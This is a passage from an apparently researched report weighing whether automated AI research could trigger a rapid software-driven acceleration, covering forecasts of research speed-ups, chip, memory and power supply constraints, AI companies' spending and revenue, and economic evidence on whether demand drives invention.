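The figure of 3.45 also depends on METR's test tasks being similar to real research. Those tasks are mostly well-defined software problems, and the research tasks that AI takes over last may be hard for reasons other than length. For example, AI might be able to do every ten-hour programming task but still be unable to decide which experiment to run.

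### How large could a software-only acceleration be?

These calculations use data from a period in which AI did only part of the research. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, starts from the point at which AI can do all of it. They imagine a company replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold while compute stays constant.

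One estimate is that software progress would immediately become 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. It is based partly on a survey of five AI researchers, whose guesses for overall AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times. The median of 8 is close to the cube root of 900, so it already allows for a fairly strong compute constraint.

After the initial jump, the outcome depends on r and on how much software can improve. They use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a median of 1.2. They put the limit on software efficiency at between a million and ten quadrillion times (10^6 to 10^16) its level when full automation begins, and reduce r steadily as software approaches that limit.

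In Davidson and Houlden's simulations, there is about a 60% chance of at least three years' worth of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten years' worth. A year's worth of progress is what AI has recently achieved per year overall, and half of that came from adding compute. Software alone would therefore have to improve by six years' worth at its usual pace to produce three years' worth of AI progress. They think thirty years' worth of progress in one year would require a major change in how AI works.

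The forecast assumes that σ is exactly 1, so a shortage of compute slows research but never caps it. If σ were 0.7 and the ceiling on research input were 5, as in one of the earlier examples, even the median initial speed-up would be impossible. Davidson and Houlden have little confidence in their specific numbers, and they consider the distance to the limits of software especially uncertain. Still, their forecast can be right even if today's feedback is below the threshold, because the forecast covers only the period after full automation.

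### Measurements that would decide between these views

In Tadepalli's simulations, how fast AI efficiency improves matters more than all the other inputs combined. None of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced a self-sustaining acceleration, but 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Existing estimates of this growth rate differ by a factor of ten. Companies could narrow the range by publishing how much computing power their models need to reach a fixed score.

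Cunningham and his co-authors say the most useful figures for their calibration would be the training compute of recent models and the split of research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems. They also suggest a randomised trial to measure how much more productive researchers become with a more capable model, which would replace the staff surveys behind the 9% estimate.

They propose an inexpensive survey to find out whether compute would limit an automated laboratory. It would ask research managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as much compute, and with both. If managers said that doubling the researchers would achieve little without more compute, Davidson and Houlden's forecast would look too high.

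Epoch AI suggests a common list of AI research tasks, modelled on O*NET, the US government's database of what workers in each occupation do. A claim that AI leads 26% of research would then mean the same thing at every company. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, says that nearly all the evidence now comes from patchy, voluntary company releases. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that after METR's assessment appeared, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks. He also defended the redactions, saying that details of what is driving the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster.

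## How fast can chips, electricity and data centres be added?

AI companies kept adding chips while their research sped up. If the supply keeps growing, any limit that computing power sets on an automated laboratory's research will keep rising. But the supply depends on factories, machines and power lines that can take years to build.

### What one more AI chip needs

An AI chip starts as a silicon wafer in a factory, usually one of TSMC's. The factory prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Another plant then mounts the processor beside stacks of fast memory, a step called advanced packaging. The finished chip goes into a data centre, which needs a grid connection or its own power station, and transformers to lower the voltage.

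Companies rarely publish waiting times, so several of these figures are rough.

| What is needed | Main suppliers | Time to get or build more |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | 3 to 5 years |
| EUV lithography machine | ASML | 1 to 2 years |
| Packaging line | Mostly TSMC | 1 to 2 years |
| Memory factory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 3 to 5 years |
| Data-centre building | Many builders | Under 2 years |
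| Large transformer | Makers in China, Europe, South Korea and elsewhere | 4 to 5 years |
| Large gas turbine | GE Vernova, Siemens Energy, Mitsubishi | Several years |
| Power station | Utilities and private developers | 3 to 5 years |
| Grid connection | The local utility | One year to many |

The transformer figure comes from *Power Is the First AI Policy*, a commentary from NYU DRI, a research institute at New York University. It says that before the AI boom, the wait for a transformer was 24 to 30 months. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated that a large expansion of gas or solar power would take three to five years from the decision to build.

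Most of these steps can overlap, so the total wait is closer to the longest one than to their sum. It can also be much shorter than the table suggests. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. A transformer can take four years to arrive, so the owners presumably order equipment long before they start building. The long waits would then mainly affect newcomers and anyone who suddenly wants far more equipment than they had planned for, as a company with newly automated researchers might.

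### More chips or better chips?

Epoch AI estimates the world's AI computing capacity from chip sales. It converts each chip into H100-equivalents by comparing the number of 8-bit operations the chip can perform with the number for Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024.

Epoch AI's growth figure of 3.3 times a year is the trend in quarterly sales since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. It includes an exceptional surge after the release of ChatGPT. According to a newer Epoch AI estimate, sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but have grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Some of the slowdown may be a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026. The total stock of computing power tripled in 2025 and was estimated in November 2026 to have grown 2.6-fold in a year.

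Epoch AI's sales table also shows how much of the growth between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025 came from better chips.

| What changed | Growth over the year |
|---|---|
| Number of chips sold | 1.2 times |
| Computing power per chip | 2.4 times |
| Total computing power sold | 2.9 times |
| Power rating of all chips sold | 2.0 times |
| Computing power per watt | 1.4 times |

Better chips seem to account for nearly all of the growth only if each of Nvidia's newer chips is counted as one. Each contains two large pieces of silicon, where the H100 has one, and counting each newer chip as two raises the growth in the number of chips from 1.2 to about 1.6 times. Chip factories therefore had to expand more than the first row suggests.

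*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the total performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025. The number of chips in them grew 1.6-fold a year, so performance per chip also grew about 1.6-fold a year.

Supply can jump when a supplier has capacity ready. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and the total computing power of the chips shipped doubled.

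### When would AI need a tenth of American generating capacity?

Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts (GW) at full load, roughly New York State's peak demand. That figure is the chips' rated power multiplied by 2.5, to allow for servers, networking, cooling and other equipment.

Estimates of the yearly gain in computing power per watt range from 1.28-fold over the long run to about 1.4-fold recently. If the gain is 1.3-fold and computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold, power demand grows by:

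2.6 / 1.3 = 2 times a year

Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, also finds that data centres' power needs have roughly doubled every year.

The United States has about 1,200 GW of generating capacity. AI worldwide would need a tenth of that amount (120 GW, four times the 2025 figure) after two doublings, at the end of 2027. It would need an amount equal to all 1,200 GW after 5.3 doublings, in spring 2031. The table shows how much these dates depend on how fast computing power grows. In the last row, computing power takes twice as long to double as in the middle row.

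| Yearly growth of computing power | Yearly growth of power demand | AI needs 120 GW | AI needs 1,200 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times | 2.5 times | mid-2027 | end of 2029 |
| 2.6 times | 2.0 times | end of 2027 | spring 2031 |
| 1.6 times | 1.24 times | mid-2032 | early 2043 |

Halving the growth rate more than triples the wait, because better efficiency then offsets over half of the remaining growth.

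The comparison is between AI chips worldwide and power stations in the United States alone. If half the chips are in the United States, as Epoch AI has assumed, American AI would reach each level in the middle row a year later. On the other hand, power stations don't run at full capacity all year. The United States generated 477 GW on average in 2023, and in the middle row AI worldwide would need that much by the end of 2029.

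The starting point is also uncertain. An earlier estimate put American AI at only 5 GW in 2025, which would mean about 10 GW worldwide. Starting at 10 GW instead of 30 would make the dates in the middle row about a year and a half later.

Most forecasters expect the doubling to end well before 2030. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in a 2025 report that all data centres used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 1.5% of the world total, and projected 945 terawatt-hours for 2030. That projection is an average of 108 GW, whereas yearly doubling would bring AI alone to 960 GW at full load by the end of 2030. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, forecast up to 327 GW for AI by 2030, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Ostrovsky writes that American AI data centres could reach 100 GW by 2030 if the trend continues, but doubling every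 year from 15 GW at the end of 2025 would take them past 200 GW before 2030.

Forecasts of how much power AI will need have tended to rise. In 2025 Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, expected American AI to need more than 50 GW by 2030. Anthropic thought the country would need at least 50 GW for AI by 2028.

### What held construction back in 2026

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that packaging and high-bandwidth memory, more than the processors themselves, limited the output of AI chips in 2025. Three companies make nearly all of this memory, and each new generation of chips needs more of it. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes, and the later B300 has 288.

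A gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory also uses about three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. As manufacturers switched production to high-bandwidth memory, ordinary memory became scarce too, and its price rose sharply from late 2025. In October 2025, SK Hynix said it had already sold its output for 2026. New factories will take time to add supply. Micron broke ground on one in Idaho in 2022 and expected to produce its first wafers there in 2027.

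Other companies lacked powered data centres for their chips. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that his problem was a shortage of buildings with power, and that he could end up with chips he couldn't plug in. NYU DRI reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of American data-centre capacity planned for 2026 faced delays or cancellation, and blames a shortage of electrical equipment. It also reports that the utility AEP Ohio had paused new data-centre connections because its grid couldn't carry the load.

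Cancelled plans are a poor measure of lost capacity, though, because developers often apply to several utilities for the same project and build only where they get a connection first. Dropping the duplicate applications doesn't reduce the capacity that gets built, whereas delaying a project loses a few months or years of use.

Local opposition can also change a project without ending it. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a large data centre after residents objected to its use of water and power. The developer continued the project outside the city limits.

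The 2.6-fold rise in computing capacity happened during the shortages, so they at most slowed growth. However, the figure counts chips sold, some of which may be in storage waiting for power.

### Ways around the grid

A company that can't get a grid connection can generate its own electricity. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. According to Ostrovsky, the turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls, and nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, spiked in nearby parts of Memphis. Large turbines now have a backlog of orders, and some companies instead install many small gas engines, which the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, describes as inefficient.

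Companies accept expensive power because leaving chips idle costs more. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion for 1.1 GW. If the equipment lasts five years, each month it sits idle waiting for power wastes almost $600 million. The 2024 study projected that by 2030 the power infrastructure for a large training run would cost about 40% as much as the chips.

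Solar power avoids the wait for turbines but needs a lot of storage. A panel in a sunny place averages about a quarter of its rated output, so 1 GW of steady power takes about 4 GW of panels. It also takes batteries that can deliver 1 GW for around 14 hours through the evening and night, while current battery systems usually provide only a few hours.

Data centres could also use the existing grid better. Utilities build for the few hours a year when demand peaks, and much of their capacity is idle the rest of the time. According to Ostrovsky, if data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, or about 22 hours of full operation, by partly shutting down at those peaks, the American grid would have room for another 76 GW. That is more than twice what all the world's AI chips needed at the end of 2025. The technical problems are considerable, especially during training, or companies would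 already be doing it. A 2025 Texas law pushes companies towards this by requiring new large users to accept power cuts in grid emergencies.

Another option is to build where power is easier to get. IFP, an American think tank, describes a proposal for a 5 GW campus in Brazil and Microsoft's investment in a company in the United Arab Emirates. Anthropic reported in 2025 that China had added over 400 GW of generating capacity in a year, against several dozen in the United States. But American export controls restrict China's access to the best chips. One Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China is therefore limited mainly by chips and the United States by power, and a company that could use American chips and build at Chinese speed would avoid both limits.

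If trends continue, a leading training run could need 10 GW of power by 2030, but the largest American power station can generate only about 7 GW. Developers could link several data centres supplied by different power stations with fibre-optic cable and train one model across all of them.

### A forecast from 2024

In 2024, the computing power used for the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI studied that year whether this growth could continue until 2030, and estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow.

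| Constraint | Largest possible run in 2030, compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Power, with training spread over several sites | 1,000 to 100,000 times |
| Chip manufacturing | 5,000 to 300,000 times |
| Training data | 3,000 to 10 million times |
| Steps that must happen in sequence | 150,000 to 5 million times |

The conclusion was that a training run about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's would likely be possible by the end of the decade, and that power would probably become the limit before chips did.

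The training trend held at first. Grok 4, the largest training run that Epoch AI lists, used about 25 times as much computing power as GPT-4 and came out 28 months later, so growth was almost exactly fourfold a year. At that rate, training runs would use 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4 around the end of 2029. Companies rarely disclose how much computing power their newest models took, so there is little evidence on whether the trend has continued in 2026.

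Power capacity for AI has grown about as fast as the study projected, or faster. It projected that North American AI capacity would grow by 47% a year, from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to about 30 GW in 2030, which implies 6.5 GW at the end of 2025. If half of the world's 30 GW was in the United States by then, the country had 15 GW, more than twice the projection. If the lower estimate of 5 GW is correct, the projection was about right. The study also projected single sites of 1 to 5 GW by 2030, and New Carlisle has already reached 1 GW.

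The order of the bottlenecks looks less certain than it did in 2024. Packaging and memory were already restricting chip production when the study appeared, and still were in 2025. By 2026 both chip and power suppliers were struggling to meet demand.

The years to 2030 may also be harder than the study assumed. It projected that a training run in 2030 would use 5,000 times as much computation as Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1, but only about 200 times as much electrical power, or 6 GW. Power would grow more slowly because chips would become four times as efficient, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would double efficiency again, and runs would last three times as long. But major laboratories already widely use 8-bit arithmetic, and training runs may reach their longest worthwhile length around 2027. Once the savings from 8-bit arithmetic and longer runs are used up, further growth will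 need more power.

### Limits on the level and limits on growth

A shortage can cap the total amount of computing power or how fast it grows, and the two caps have very different effects. Suppose the world's stock of computing power was 1 unit at the end of 2024 and tripled to 3 during 2025. The table shows four possible paths from there.

| Limit | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
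| None, with growth of 2.6 times a year | 3 | 7.8 | 20 | 53 | 137 |
| Chip suppliers' yearly output stays at its 2025 level | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| AI's power supply stays fixed after 2026 | 3 | 7.8 | 10 | 13 | 17 |
| The stock stays fixed after 2026 | 3 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 7.8 |

In the second row, computing power keeps increasing, but its growth rate falls from 67% in 2026 to 22% in 2029. Computing power could grow even with a fixed electricity supply. If companies replaced old chips with more efficient ones and so raised their computing power per watt by 30% a year, their total computing power would still double about every two years and eight months. That would take a lot of replacement chips, so it works only if chip supply isn't also limiting growth.

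Only the last row has the fixed stock of chips that most discussions of a software-only loop assume. In the other rows, new chips help research even if automated researchers don't. If experiment compute has a weight of two-thirds and the elasticity of substitution is 1, a 2.6-fold yearly increase in experiment compute is enough to multiply research input by 1.9 each year. In the second row, that multiple falls to about 1.14 by 2029.

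In the Forethought simulations, an explosion takes 5 to 16 months, less time than it takes to build a chip factory or get a large power transformer delivered. Nearly all the chips delivered in that time would come from orders and factories planned years earlier. Neither a shortage of new factories nor a sudden order for more could therefore change whether a software-only loop was strong enough to run on existing chips.

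A single laboratory can get more computing power faster by taking a larger share of what exists than by waiting for new factories. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, or about a twelfth of the world total of roughly 20 million implied by Epoch AI's sales table. A company at the start of an acceleration could therefore multiply its computing power several times from the existing supply, provided it could outbid the other users.

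## Would there be enough money and demand to pay for faster progress?

Much of the money now used to outbid other users for chips comes from investors and the older businesses of large technology firms, not from AI customers. Faster research would need someone to keep paying until customers covered the cost, and buyers for whatever it produced.

### Who pays for AI now

Two economists, Wachter and Wachter (2026), try to infer AI's future effect on growth from what firms invest today. They put the capital spending of five American technology firms at $155 billion in 2022, about $380 billion in 2025 and a forecast $755 billion in 2026. Most of this spending now goes on chips and data centres, though it also includes things like Amazon's warehouses. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) found that Amazon, Alphabet (Google's owner), Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion in the third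 quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier.

Until recently, these four companies could easily pay for this out of what they earned. In the first nine months of 2025, their operations brought in $144 billion more than they invested. In the same period of 2026, the surplus was $1.3 billion, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, a Turkish news report. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that three of the four, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, together spent $45.2 billion more than they took in during the third quarter.

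They fill the gap by borrowing, selling shares and keeping cash they used to return to shareholders. Alphabet and Meta spent over $66 billion buying back their own shares in the first nine months of 2025, and nothing in the same months of 2026. Four of the big spenders and the software company Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in that time, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Meta also wants to raise up to $95 billion by selling new shares.

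Investors have become nervous about whether there will be enough money and demand. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* reports that Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion of market value in one day in October 2026, after its search advertising grew at the slowest pace in five quarters. Alphabet's managers admit that AI answers don't yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search links, so AI may be weakening one of the businesses that pay for it.

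The best figures on what customers pay come from the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed on October 26. An American company must publish this document before it sells shares to the public. The table uses the figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*.

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.04 billion | $0.6 billion |
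| 2024 | $0.4 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $8.1 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $0.7 billion |

American rules require auditors to check the annual figures, but not the half-year ones. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites Bloomberg's third-quarter figure of $16.8 billion, which is also unaudited. OpenAI's revenue figures come from company statements and press reports, and are unaudited too.

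Anthropic's business nearly covered its costs in the half-year, although headlines reported a loss of $80.7 billion. About $72 billion of that loss is an accounting charge, which arose because a rise in the company's value increased the recorded value of the notes it owes investors.

Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power are a bigger worry. Totals range from the $441 billion in the headline of Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, to Mowshowitz's figure of roughly $800 billion. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic brings in about $67 billion a year. Some contracts run until 2033, so the company doesn't have to pay everything at once, but it can meet its commitments only if revenue keeps growing quickly or investors make up the difference.

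### When would AI spending outgrow the economy?

The capital spending of the five firms rose by an average of 49% a year between 2022 and 2026. The American economy produces about $30 trillion a year, the figure in The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP*. If that was its size in 2025 and it grows by 5% a year before inflation is taken out, $755 billion is 2.4% of its output in 2026. The share then grows by a factor of 1.49/1.05, or about 1.42, each year:

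- 2027: 3.4%
- 2028: 4.8%
- 2029: 6.8%
- 2032: just over 19%
- 2033: 27%

Spending would therefore pass 5% of GDP in 2029 and 20% in 2033. These dates depend on the growth rate, and the table's fastest rate is the one the four largest spenders reached in the first nine months of 2026.

| Yearly growth of spending | Passes 5% of GDP | Passes 20% of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2031 | 2039 |
| 49% | 2029 | 2033 |
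| 93% | 2028 | 2030 |

Bank of America's forecast for 2027, $1,163 billion, is close to the middle row.

A country can spend 5% of its income on one technology for a while. British spending on railway building reached about 7% of national income in 1847, shortly before the boom collapsed. But 20% of national income is more than American businesses and households now invest in everything, including houses.

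The calculation compares worldwide spending with the output of one country. World output is roughly four times as large, so using it instead would delay each date in the middle row by about four years. But the five firms are not the only spenders. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, plans to invest $88 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua.

AI might also make the economy grow faster, but that would help little. If American GDP grew by 10% a year instead of 5%, spending in the middle row would pass 20% of GDP only one year later than it otherwise would, because that spending grows by 49% a year.

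The economist Basil Halperin calls this "running out of GDP" in an unpublished paper. Cunningham and colleagues, including Halperin, count it among the best evidence against an acceleration, because productivity may not grow fast enough to support ever-larger research budgets. World Commerce Review's *The tension between AI and productivity* reaches the same conclusion from the cost of training a model, which rose about 2.5-fold a year from 2016 to 2023. At that rate, training one model would cost $60 billion in 2030 and nearly $6 trillion in 2035.

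### What slower spending would do to AI progress

Computing power would keep growing even if spending only kept pace with the economy, because chips improve. Epoch AI assumes that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing power each year. At that rate, the amount companies buy would double every year if their spending grew 49% a year. If spending grew only 5% a year, the amount would still rise 42% a year, doubling about every two years.

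In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modelled how a compute slowdown would affect time horizon, METR's measure of task length. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and steady gains in efficiency require steady growth in experiment compute.

A shortage of chips therefore slows the growth of both computing power and algorithmic efficiency. If r is 1 and computing power triples every year, algorithmic efficiency eventually triples every year too, and the product of the two grows ninefold a year. If computing power grew only 1.7-fold a year (the square root of 3), efficiency would eventually do the same, and the product would grow threefold. Halving the exponential growth rate of computing power thus halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

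One forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows at about its old rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In that forecast, AI systems complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years, because that milestone comes later and more of the remaining progress has to happen in the slow period.

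The evidence for the model is fairly thin. If it is right, the horizon should rise in the same proportion to training compute in every family of AI models that share an algorithm. The researchers tested this in two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between AI models and benchmarks. But the line flattened somewhat for the largest AI models, and the researchers don't consider the test decisive.

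The dates are also becoming outdated. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon, counts a month of work as about 167 hours. Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours in spring 2026, which leaves about 3.4 doublings to reach a month. Even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, that would take until spring 2028. The first milestone could then arrive before OpenAI's projected slowdown has much effect, though METR's measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

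Whitfill and colleagues assume that research labour doesn't limit algorithmic progress, which rules out a software-only loop from the start. Their result shows how much a shortage of money would slow AI if automated researchers couldn't make up for missing chips, but it isn't evidence that they couldn't. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* predicts a milder slowdown, because companies would put more effort into algorithms when chips became harder to afford.

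### Could AI earn the money itself?

One reply is that better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening inside individual companies.

When a company spends a fixed share of its revenue on chips, the added computing power can bring in revenue to buy more chips. This loop can accelerate on its own only if 1% more computing power brings in more than 1% more revenue, so the threshold is again an elasticity of 1. If revenue rises by less than that, growth fades unless outside investors provide more money.

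Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, while its spending on computing power, still its largest cost at $8.9 billion, grew far more slowly. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reports that the company made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter. These figures look encouraging, but the company's algorithms were also improving, and it may have taken some customers from competitors, which doesn't bring the industry any extra money. Growth has also slowed, with revenue rising about 2.4-fold from the first quarter to the second and 1.45-fold from the second to the third. The latter rate would still more than quadruple revenue in a year if it continued.

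If data-centre equipment lasts five years and companies keep buying $755 billion of it a year, AI services will eventually have to earn roughly $755 billion a year just to replace what wears out. They will have to earn more to cover electricity, staff and any profit. The replacement bill is about 5% of the roughly $15 trillion a year that American employers pay in wages and benefits, so an AI system that could do a twentieth of their workers' work at the same price would earn enough to cover it. A company selling automated researchers would probably have no trouble finding customers at that price.

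In a survey of over 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. The investment in AI makes more sense if investors expect much larger gains. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the spending planned up to 2027 is consistent with investors expecting a sudden boom that makes the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive, though investors could be wrong.

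Funding for AI may run short before the revenue arrives, even if the investment would eventually have paid for itself. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026), some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week. After a cut of that size, a company that relies on selling shares can raise a quarter less for the same stake, even if its models are just as good as before.

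A shortage of money would affect a laboratory much less if it already had its chips, because a software-only loop doesn't have to wait for customers. Anthropic had $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, and Mowshowitz reads its core business plan as an attempt to close this loop. A shortage would therefore slow the growth of computing power first, and would slow the loop only if the laboratory had to sell time on its chips to pay its bills.

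### Does demand drive invention?

Inventors outside AI laboratories usually need a market. The economist Jacob Schmookler argued in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966) that demand largely determines what people invent. He sorted American patents by the industry that would use each invention, then compared the number of patents with how much that industry invested. Patents on railway equipment rose and fell with railway investment over about a century, and changes in investment usually came first. Industries that invested 1% more than others had about 1% more patents on the equipment they used.

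One of his examples is the horseshoe. Americans kept patenting improvements to it throughout the late nineteenth century, but the patents dwindled when engines replaced horses. Inventors could presumably have improved horseshoes further, but nobody would have paid for the improvements.

The economists David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg objected in 1979 that demand explains too little about when inventions appear. People wanted cures for infections for thousands of years but got them only after scientists understood bacteria. Sales and patents can also be correlated because good inventions attract investment. To show that demand causes invention, a researcher therefore needs a market that grew for reasons unrelated to the technology.

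*Market Size in Innovation* (2004), by Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn, examines how the size of a market affects the number of new drugs developed for it. As the American baby-boom generation aged, the market for drugs that young people take shrank relative to the market for drugs that middle-aged people take, and drug research had not caused this shift. Acemoglu and Linn calculated the potential market for each category of drug from the ages and incomes of its users, and compared it with drug approvals between 1970 and 2000. When a category's potential market grew by 1%, the number of new non-generic drugs in that category rose by about 4%, and the number of new drugs including generics rose by about 6%.

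In *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004), Amy Finkelstein tested whether companies worked on new vaccines after American policy changes made existing ones more profitable. She studied three changes: a law that protected the makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits, a 1991 recommendation that all infants be vaccinated against hepatitis B, and the 1993 decision to cover flu vaccination under Medicare, the public insurance for older people. Clinical trials of new vaccines against the affected diseases rose 2.5-fold compared with trials for other diseases. Each extra dollar of expected yearly revenue led to about six cents of extra research spending a year.

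She found no similar increase in patents or in research before clinical trials. Companies seem to have used candidates they already had, which suggests that demand can speed up the last steps of development without producing new science.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. In *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2015), Pierre Dubois and colleagues used worldwide sales and found that a 1% larger market led to only 0.23% more new drugs. If that held for large changes, doubling the market would produce 17% more drugs. Using Acemoglu and Linn's figure of 4%, doubling the market would produce 16 times as many. That is hard to believe, and mainly shows that one can't extend an estimate based on gradual population ageing that far.

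### Cheap inventions in a market that doesn't grow

These studies looked at changes in market size, whereas automated researchers would change the cost of inventing. A company goes ahead with a product when it expects to earn more than it spends, so cheaper research makes smaller markets worth serving. A drug for a rare disease that could never have earned back $1 billion in development costs might earn back $100 million.

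Suppose companies make enough profit from sales to cover $100 billion of development a year. Each new product costs $1 billion, with $400 million for research and $600 million for testing, factories and marketing, so companies can afford 100 new products a year. If research became free, each product would cost $600 million and they could afford about 167. If all the costs fell tenfold, they could afford 1,000, but each would have, on average, a tenth of the sales that each of the original 100 had.

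So cheaper research can produce more inventions even in fixed markets, but each fall in costs gives only a one-off increase, and further increases need costs to keep falling. The second effect in the example, falling sales per product, might matter more. The tenth drug for high blood pressure takes most of its patients from the other nine, and adds much less to health than the first did. Buyers can also turn down a product that works, as most airlines did with the supersonic Concorde.

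Some inventions create their own demand. A cheap cure for a disease nobody can treat today would not have to share an existing market, since patients or their insurers would pay for it by spending less on something else. The horseshoe example fits that case poorly. The market-size studies show how companies divide their effort between known markets, but they are much weaker evidence about how large the total can get.

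### Much more code, few more users

Programming is the first field in which AI has made a kind of design work much cheaper. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where many programmers store and share their work. They compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similar developers one year earlier, at six stages between a line of code and a finished release.

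| What they counted | Level after adopting AI tools (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Requests to merge changes into a project | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

People may start using a new tool just as a busy period begins. To check this, the researchers repeated the analysis for two products without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits and the other raised them by about 23%, compared with 109% for AI agents that work alongside a programmer. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from enthusiasm, but most is probably real.

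Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to people, who still have to review code and decide what to release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at the next stage is 0.25. With the weights they estimate, an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 59% if AI only wrote code. Newer agents have already exceeded that figure because they help at several stages, and the researchers expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as AI takes over more stages.

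The 30% figure for releases may be too low. It combines the effects of autocomplete and of agents that work alongside the programmer. The newest agents, which work alone, can't publish releases, so the researchers counted their effect as zero, but their code presumably helps some people release more.

These findings don't measure demand, since a release can go unused. The researchers therefore also tracked new programs in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in two of the four. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, didn't rise in any marketplace, and a larger share of new apps had hardly any users.

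The researchers can't tell whether the additional apps are bad or people need time to find the good ones. Demand may also be limited because people usually take time for a new app from an old one. Consumer apps are probably close to the worst case for the value of cheap invention, because app stores already had plenty of them. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which can save money without any downloads.

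### If machines do the work, who buys the products?

AI companies hope to earn money that now goes to workers, but workers are also customers. In *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009), the software entrepreneur Martin Ford asks readers to imagine a tunnel full of moving lights. Each light is a person, and its brightness represents that person's spending power. Businesses line the walls and depend on the light for revenue. When a business replaces workers with machines, its costs fall and some lights dim. Ford argues that once most businesses have done this, too little spending is left for any of them to survive.

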